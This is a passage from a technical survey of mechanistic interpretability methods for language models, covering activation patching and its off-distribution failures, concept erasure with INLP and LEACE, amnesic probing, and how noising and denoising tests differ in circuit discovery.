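Grant and colleagues show that divergence is hard to avoid even when every inserted number is itself natural. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre (5, 5) and radius 1. The points (6, 5) and (5, 6) are both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first neuron's value from (6, 5) into (5, 6) gives (6, 6), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Each neuron has a value that is normal for the class, but the two values never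 occur together. They prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce such points for almost any shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every value of one neuron can occur with every value of the other.

They then measured divergence in three methods that researchers use on language models. The first adds the difference between two groups' average activations. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns by gradient descent which directions to patch so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In all three, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

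Grant and colleagues divide these divergences into harmless and pernicious ones. In the simplest harmless case, the network next multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, and the divergence is a vector n in the null space of W, meaning that Wn = 0. Then W(h + n) = Wh, so the divergence disappears. A divergence is also harmless if the output of later layers depends only on the sign of a number and the patch changes only its size.

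A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. One example is a small network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if the units' summed activity is above zero, and otherwise to class B. Natural inputs of class A activate either the first unit (0.25) or the second (0.5), while inputs of class B activate none. The researcher takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes and adds it to a class B input. For one of the two class B inputs, the sum rises to 0.5 and the network assigns the input to class A, as the researcher hoped. But all of this activity comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. The result looks like confirmation but doesn't show how the network recognises class A.

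The mean of the two natural class A activations gives a sum of exactly zero in this network, so the network would assign that mean to class B. A mean can therefore be misleading even when it lies between natural activations.

A divergence can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives the answer "A" while another number in the network is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the answer switches to a third class, C, which normally requires a value above 1. Testing the patch in only a few contexts could easily miss this.

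Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim. A hidden pathway invalidates a claim about how the model normally works, but not a claim only that a patch can control the output. Grant and colleagues have no general test for distinguishing harmful divergence from harmless divergence. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations towards the average of natural activations with the same intended meaning. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. However, the penalty reduces both kinds of divergence, and they caution that it may not remove hidden pathways.

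### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued over a concrete case of this problem. In subspace patching, the researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If u is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

a(x) + (u·a(x′) − u·a(x)) u.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can succeed for the wrong reason. Their toy network copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. The third value carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

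Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two values changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The variation in the disconnected value has pushed the dormant one away from 0, so the patch misleadingly appears to have found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used DAS to search the MLP block of layer 8 for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. This block lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Mover heads but contributes little to the known circuit. At least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations are disconnected, because the block compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 outputs. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream after the same layer.

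| Fall in logit difference (over 100% means that the wrong name wins on average) | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Patching the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the signal. No direction in the stream is strictly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the Name Mover heads cannot read. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly helps the model. They still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that switch a recalled fact, for example from Paris to Rome, but these also failed once they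 removed the disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly object that natural activations usually vary along disconnected directions too, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third hidden value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects that value.

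This counterexample depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues do not rescale the remaining vector to length 1, so the patch is weaker. They expect that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but the formula above gives an output of 5 again when the vector has length 1. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also gives 5 after its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled. Because the toy network has a single output, removing the disconnected part always leaves the same direction, so the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. The general point about geometry still holds, since a disconnected part is not enough to show that a direction is bad.

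Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a component that moves the log-odds halfway is important even if it never changes the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction may therefore have learned only to output the other answer.

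The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, their direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended on about 70% of prompts, and their direction in the MLP block did so on about 4%. The −8% result from patching the whole MLP block is the best evidence on whether the block normally carries the name's position, and it counts against that claim. This result does not depend on how anyone divides up a direction. Neither group could show how often successful patches in real models work by the wrong route, because nobody knew the right route in advance.

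### Detecting success by the wrong route

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoid this problem by planting hidden pathways in real models. They added 24 units at a time to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each unit becomes active only when its input exceeds a threshold, set just above the highest value on any benchmark prompt. The units therefore stay inactive on these prompts and don't change the model's behavior, but an intervention can activate them. After a successful intervention, Liu and Chen switch the planted units off. If the answer flips back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

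The experiments included 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Some pathways wrote directly to the output. Others drove one or 64 of the model's existing neurons beyond their normal range. The most difficult kind drove 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so that only the combination was unnatural.

The table shows how well three kinds of detector distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5.

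| Detector | Pathways with some unit outside its normal range | Pathways with every unit in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations at the patched site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later layers towards natural activations, then limiting the neurons | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distance between a patched activation and natural ones does not reliably separate genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones. On the pronoun task, this measure scores below 0.5 for every model, so the patched activations in wrong-mechanism successes tend to be closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to trigger a planted pathway that favours the desired answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

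Their own detector reruns the model and forces each neuron downstream of the patch back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the preference for that answer disappears, the answer depended on unusual activity. The high scores in the middle column are unsurprising, because these pathways violate exactly the ranges that the detector enforces, and Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are a better test, and the results there vary widely between models and tasks. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, none of Liu and Chen's detectors was reliably better than chance.

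This also casts doubt on simpler tools. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations that lie far from natural ones, scaling the distance by the natural spread in each direction. It then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is large and harmless if it is small. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, a distance of this type scored between 0.28 and 0.82. Effect size is unlikely to help much, since a genuine patch of an important component should also have a large effect.

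Interventions fitted by gradient descent need particular care. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the easily visible kinds of planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task got more than half of their margin from those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS could not use the directions carrying the genuine signal, its remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted pathways, even with the penalty. Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation, but it may have the same problem because it also uses gradient descent to find values that give the desired output.

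In the original models, which had no planted pathways, Liu and Chen found little sign that successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. At most 0.8% of successes did so for ordinary patching, mean differences and unrestricted DAS. When they excluded only the main direction of variation, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes showed this dependence. They think this suggests that the genuine signal extends over many directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, restricted DAS succeeded 154 times on the "is" or "are" task, and 49 of those successes did show the dependence. Without a planted answer, nobody can confirm that these 49 used the wrong mechanism.

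The check also misses most wrong-mechanism successes in which every unit stays within its normal range. On planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80–94% when units left their normal ranges. Makelov and colleagues' concern therefore remains open for pathways that consist only of unusual combinations of normal values.

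## Checking whether the information is gone

A total ablation removes all information about the input from one component's output, but not necessarily from the model. If another head writes the same information to the residual stream, every later layer still receives it. Later heads can also attend to the original tokens and recompute it. If the model still answers correctly, it may not need the information, or it may have obtained it elsewhere.

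To find out what information remains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as the repeated name or a word's part of speech. If the probe is accurate, the property can be decoded from those activations, though the model may not use it.

### Training a new probe after the intervention

One common way to remove a property is to take the direction w that a probe uses, scaled to length 1, and delete the activation's component along it:

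h′ = h − (w·h)w.

The old probe then fails by construction, so *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trained a new probe on h′ to check whether the information was gone. The tests used small sequence models that tracked, for example, the nesting depth of brackets or whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones (its parity). For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion. For Mamba, an architecture without attention, accuracy on parity went from 98.7% to 98.8%.

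Jiang explains this with an activation that stores a label y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first number, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. The model fails if its later layers use the first copy, even though y is still fully decodable, and is unaffected if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the transformer's task accuracy by nearly a third without affecting the new probe.

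A new probe is also more flexible than the model. The later layers keep their old weights after the intervention, so they can use a second copy of the information only if they already respond to it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Since one direction is rarely enough, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeat the deletion. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has four steps:

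1. Train a linear classifier with weight matrix W to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of W, so that W maps them all to zero and the classifier gives them all the same scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

INLP guarantees only that the linear classifiers trained along the way no longer work. Whether another linear classifier would succeed is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the data, the training method and the stopping rule. INLP gives no guarantee about non-linear classifiers. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

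### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. The formula is based on a theorem that, for every convex loss, the best linear predictor of a label is no better than the best constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the label.

In one half of the proof, convexity of the loss implies that the predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its output at the class's mean activation. If all classes have the same mean activation, the predictor therefore cannot achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.

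Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every entry of the activation. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − A⁺PA(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix A rescales the centred activations so that they have equal variance in all directions. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the label, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original activations removes their covariance with the label. For a label with k values, this removes at most k − 1 directions.

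The guarantee holds exactly on the data used to compute these averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it may not hold on new data. It also does not cover every measure of success, because a linear score can still rank the two classes better than chance when their means are equal.

### A concept that linear probes miss

Suppose an activation consists of two independent signs, h = (s₁, s₂), each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the running example, s₁ could be +1 if "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, and s₂ could be +1 if the first name is the one repeated. The product c = s₁s₂ is then +1 exactly when the repeated name is "Mary".

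The concept c is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so logistic regression, which minimises a convex loss, learns nothing. LEACE finds no covariance and returns every activation unchanged. INLP stops after its first probe fails. A linear check would therefore report that c is absent, although the activation determines it completely. (A hand-picked line could still classify three of the four points correctly, because accuracy is not a convex loss.)

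A non-linear probe recovers c easily. Let ReLU(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

ReLU(s₁ + s₂) + ReLU(−s₁ − s₂)

is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. Two neurons in the next MLP block could do the same and write c to the stream as an ordinary linear signal. But the probe's success doesn't show that the model does this, because the probe may compute a product that the model never computes.

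A linear probe can also fail to detect a loss of information. Erasing s₁ leaves (0, s₂), which contains no information about c, but a linear probe for c would be at chance both before and after the erasure.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) measures erasure in real models by the share of mutual information removed, which also counts non-linear dependence. The paper reports that LEACE left some information about the concept, but its results don't establish whether the cause was non-linear encoding or misleading correlations in the data.

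Non-linear erasers exist, but testing them is harder because no single probe covers all non-linear classifiers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests the same erased text representations with three kinds of probe. On one dataset, where always guessing the majority label gives 50.1% accuracy, a neural network reached 52.9% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the eraser kept fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information. Some non-linear methods are also limited in practice because an edited vector must have the original activation's dimension before a researcher can put it back into the model, as *MANCE* (2026) notes. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can block every non-linear classifier without damaging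 other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

### Amnesic probing

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to erase that property and then let the model finish its computation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They used INLP to remove one grammatical property at a time from the final layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

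The experiment includes two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because deleting hundreds of directions damages the model whatever information they contain. The second gives the correct label back as an extra input and trains the word-prediction layer to use it. Accuracy should then recover if it fell because the property was removed.

The table shows accuracy when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Without any intervention, it was about 94%.

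| Property removed | Directions | Accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
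| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The phrase-boundary result is the clearest evidence that a model need not use what a probe can decode. A linear probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. The best evidence of use is for coarse part of speech, where removal lowered accuracy by 32 points and the random control lowered it by only 4. The dependency result is weak because the ablation removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal.

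The second control is also less strict than it looks, because the label and the extra training raise even an undamaged model's score by 3 to 4 points. This is why several scores exceed the original 94%. Recovery shows that the label can compensate for the damage, but the intervention may have removed other things too.

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and probed later ones. After they removed coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal. The sign-product example shows one way this can happen, since a later layer can turn non-linear information back into a linear signal.

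### Removing correlated features

INLP relies on a probe for a concept to pick out the features that encode it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe may also use other features, even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. A probe trained to separate the classes by the widest possible margin will use other features if they widen the margin.

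In a small example of this damage, each activation is a pair (p, m), where the concept is the sign of p and the model's task depends only on the sign of m. The activations are (1, 1) and (3, −1) for a positive concept, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) for a negative one. Separating them by p alone gives a margin of 1, but separating them by p + m gives √2, so the probe learns the direction (1, 1). Projecting out that direction moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so the model can no longer do its task on those inputs, although it never used the concept. The other two points become (2, −2) and (−2, 2), from which a new probe can still decode the concept. A second round of INLP removes the remaining direction, which sets all four activations to zero.

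Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help with the task. One of these classifiers predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, with the presence of negation words as the concept. Running INLP on the concept reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data given to INLP. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

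Removing random directions would probably not reveal the error, because this rarely removes the specific features the task needs. Giving the label back is a better check, but a label that correlates with the task can partly replace the lost task features.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that earlier critics tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, when the question is whether the model already uses it. This does not answer Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, which kept the task classifier frozen.

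Canby and colleagues' measurements are more useful. They trained separate probes on data in which the target property and another property were independent, then used them to score how completely each intervention changed the target property (completeness) and how little it changed the other (selectivity). In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A related method that pushes activations towards the opposite value scored 1.00 and 0.72. However, the probes were trained only on unedited activations, so INLP's low completeness score may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs. A perfect score for reversing a property also doesn't mean that the original information is gone, since the original value can be worked out from the reversed one. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied these scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

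### Smaller edits

Another reply is to use a more precise eraser. In the example with p and m, LEACE turns each activation into (−m, m), which removes the concept and keeps the task information. Before LEACE, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection along the difference between class means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

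Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated amnesic probing with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Method | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
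| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. The other methods passed every time and lowered accuracy much less. Removing dependency information with LEACE lowered accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP. So BERT does use these properties, as the early results suggested, but its accuracy depends far less on their linear form in the last layer than those results implied.

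The choice of eraser also changes where a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, the effect peaked at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed only 17.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer in turn so that later layers could not restore it. They fitted each eraser to activations that earlier erasers had changed. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no effect. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. Missing information cannot explain a loss above that baseline, so some of the harm must come from spoofing.

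When the concept and the task are correlated, even an ideal linear eraser that works over the whole dataset must either destroy the linear task signal or leave the concept linearly decodable within a task class. He and colleagues prove this for two binary labels. Suppose erasure makes the concept's class means equal both overall and within each task class. Each task class then has a single mean, whatever the concept's value. The two concept groups contain different proportions of the task classes, so their overall means can match only if the task classes also share a mean, which leaves no linear task signal. In four vision models, He and colleagues found that the concept remained linearly decodable within task classes after LEACE.

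### Erasing a property the model may need

Jiang combined INLP with a new probe and a random control to test whether models depended on the information. On parity and a task that tracks permutations, deleting a single probe direction had reduced the small models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the directions found by INLP reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The models therefore depended strongly on the information, even though deleting single directions had almost no effect.

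But the erasure was often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 directions, out of 128 dimensions, while the probe was still above chance. In larger pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Deleting the directions still removed 71% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy on parity, compared with 2.4% for random directions.

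One run of the small Mamba model on parity gave the opposite result. INLP reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%) by removing only 23 directions, and the model still solved the task as well as before. Either the model did not depend on parity information at that layer, or it used that information in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

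## Tests of necessity and tests of sufficiency

The Mamba model did not need the directions Jiang erased, but it may normally use them. Researchers can learn more by also running the opposite experiment, in which they supply a component's clean activation to a run that lacks it.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it is enough to produce the behaviour in a stated setting. Researchers test necessity by noising, which means putting the component's corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour fails. They test sufficiency by denoising, which means putting its clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Sufficiency depends on the setting because no component produces an answer alone, and even a head restored in a corrupted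 run relies on later layers to turn its output into a prediction.

### Four tests of a circuit

With a circuit, a researcher can intervene on the circuit or on its complement, and in either direction.

| Intervention | Property tested | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit in a clean run | Necessity | The behaviour fails |
| Ablate the complement in a clean run | Sufficiency | The behaviour survives |
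| Restore the circuit in a corrupted run | Sufficiency | The behaviour returns |
| Restore the complement in a corrupted run | Necessity | The behaviour stays absent |

Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted complement. If all components worked in parallel, the two tests would be the same. In a deep network they differ, because the components that the researcher leaves alone recompute their outputs. After the researcher ablates the complement, each circuit component computes its output from what the earlier circuit components pass on. When the researcher restores the circuit, each circuit component's output is set to its value from the clean run, in which the whole model was intact.

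Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone has no effect. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. A successful restoration therefore shows only that the restored components form a cross-section of the circuit that all the relevant information passes through. Ablating everything outside the circuit is a stricter test, because every step inside the circuit has to work.

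Restoring the complement is harder to interpret. On the IOI task, an MLP block after the Name Mover heads may lie outside the circuit, but its clean activation can already contain the name those heads copied. If restoring it brings back "Mary", this doesn't show that the model could have produced the name without the circuit. Ablating the circuit in a clean run avoids this problem.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming a proposed circuit by ablating its complement, using corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. For exploration they prefer prompts that differ narrowly, which reduces the tendency of denoising to detect too little and of noising to detect too much. None of the four tests shows that a circuit is as small as it could be, since the whole model would pass them all.

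### AND, OR and additive combinations

Whether a component looks necessary or sufficient depends on how the model combines it with others. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds the three basic cases, AND, OR and additive, in a one-layer transformer with two heads, A and B. Each head outputs 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and a nonlinear function acts on their sum t. The function ReLU(t − 1) gives an AND gate, and 1 − ReLU(1 − t) gives an OR gate. In the additive case, the function is ReLU(t) and B outputs 1.5 when intact.

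In the table, 1 under A or B stands for a clean activation and 0 for a corrupted one.

| A | B | Starting from the clean run | Starting from the corrupted run | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No change | Denoise both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | Noise A | Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Noise B | Denoise A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Noise both | No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

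With AND, noising A breaks the output, but denoising A does not restore it because B is still corrupted. With OR, noising A has no effect because B is still clean, but denoising A alone restores the output. In the additive case, noising or denoising A changes the output by 1. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND where one head depends on an earlier one, and OR where two heads can do the same job.

Noising B and denoising A lead to the same row of the table, so in a gate this simple the two experiments differ only in which run the researcher compares the result with.

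### Gates that circuit discovery misses

Automated methods for finding circuits mostly use noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of method:

- Greedy search tries removing one edge at a time, and removes it for good if the output barely changes. In an OR gate, it discards whichever input it tests first, then keeps the other because nothing else supports the output.
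- Gradient-based estimation approximates the effect of each edge while all the others stay intact. Neither OR input then appears to matter.
- Learned masks choose all the edges together under a limit on their number. They keep one OR input, because a second would use up an edge without improving the output.

The table gives the number of inputs that each method finds in a gate with two.

| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
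|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient-based estimation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Learned masks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three methods find both inputs of an additive gate in either direction. The results in the toy transformer matched these predictions.

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds, using either noising alone or noising combined with denoising, and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges found with learned masks, noising alone produced about 90 more disagreements than the combined method. The difference was 22 with greedy search and 5 with gradient-based estimation. They attribute the extra variation to arbitrary choices between OR inputs. This is plausible, but with learned masks the combined method averages two separately trained masks, which would reduce random variation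 even if the model had no OR gates.

Removing a circuit found with both directions also did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found with noising alone. When Chen and colleagues ablated everything outside each circuit instead, the two kinds of circuit performed similarly for greedy search and learned masks. The two tests gave different results because a circuit can preserve the behaviour with every AND input but only one input from each OR gate, so a sufficiency test can't reveal that the other OR inputs are missing. A necessity test can't reveal missing AND inputs, because removing every OR input and just one input from each AND gate can be enough to destroy the behaviour.

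### Interaction effects in patching

Real components are rarely pure AND or OR inputs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Let Y(r, m) be the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on input r and the component takes its activation from input m. With clean input x and corrupted input x′, the two patching effects are

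noising effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′),

denoising effect = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′).

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

interaction = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x) + Y(x′, x′).

For input A of the gates above, the interaction is 1 with AND, −1 with OR and 0 in the additive case.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because only the component carries information from the clean input. They argue that noising, the usual measure of importance, mixes this pure effect with the interaction. Treating the denoising effect as the starting point is partly a convention, since one could equally start from the noising effect and subtract the interaction to get the denoising effect. Each measures the component's effect in one context, and the two are equal only when the interaction is zero.

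To see why distance matters, suppose the output is the product rm of a number r from the rest of the model and a number m from the component. If moving from the corrupted to the clean input raises them by δ_r and δ_m, the interaction is δ_r δ_m. Doubling either change doubles the interaction. For a real model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_mᵀ H δ_r,

where δ_m and δ_r are the changes that the component and everything bypassing it make to the residual stream. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction therefore cannot exceed the product of the two distances and the largest curvature in that region. It is zero if the later layers act linearly there.

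They tested this by gradually moving the activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from clean to corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. They also ranked the heads by noising effect and again by denoising effect. The rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differ in one word, and at 0.919 on IOI when the names swapped roles. When the corrupted IOI prompt contained three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, so some of this disagreement may be noise among heads with almost no effect.

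But it also affects heads that matter a lot. The table shows effects on the logit difference with unrelated names, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Ranks are out of 144.

| Head and role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6, Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
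| 8.6, S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5, detects repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |

A researcher who used only noising would conclude that head 9.6 harms the model, but denoising ranks it second. The last two heads show the opposite pattern because of the choice of corrupted prompt, which contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring a head that helps direct attention to "Mary" cannot bring back a name that isn't in the prompt. Restoring a Name Mover head can, because its output already contains the name.

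Components can also interact when a researcher ablates them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should predict an ending above 32. They measured the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the others. Ablating MLP block 1 of GPT-2 small lowered this difference by 0.374, and ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This excess is the cross-interaction of the two blocks. It is positive because each block matters more when the other is ablated, as with the inputs of an OR gate. For blocks 0 and 1, the cross-interaction was −0.286, as one would expect if block 1 depends on the output of block 0.

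For a larger set of components, the total effect is the sum of the individual noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. Scores for single components therefore don't determine the effect of ablating the whole set.

### Why simple remedies fail

Ranking components by denoising leaves the interaction out, but it also drops most of the heads that detect the repeated name on IOI with unrelated names. Noising places all nine of these early heads in the top 26, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, while denoising places only one there. Noising underrates other heads, ranking four backup heads at 15–128 that denoising ranks at 4–12.

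A researcher could instead choose prompts that differ less. When the names only swap roles, noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically, but noising leaves all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the names are unrelated. Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it also hides heads that contribute mainly through that interaction.

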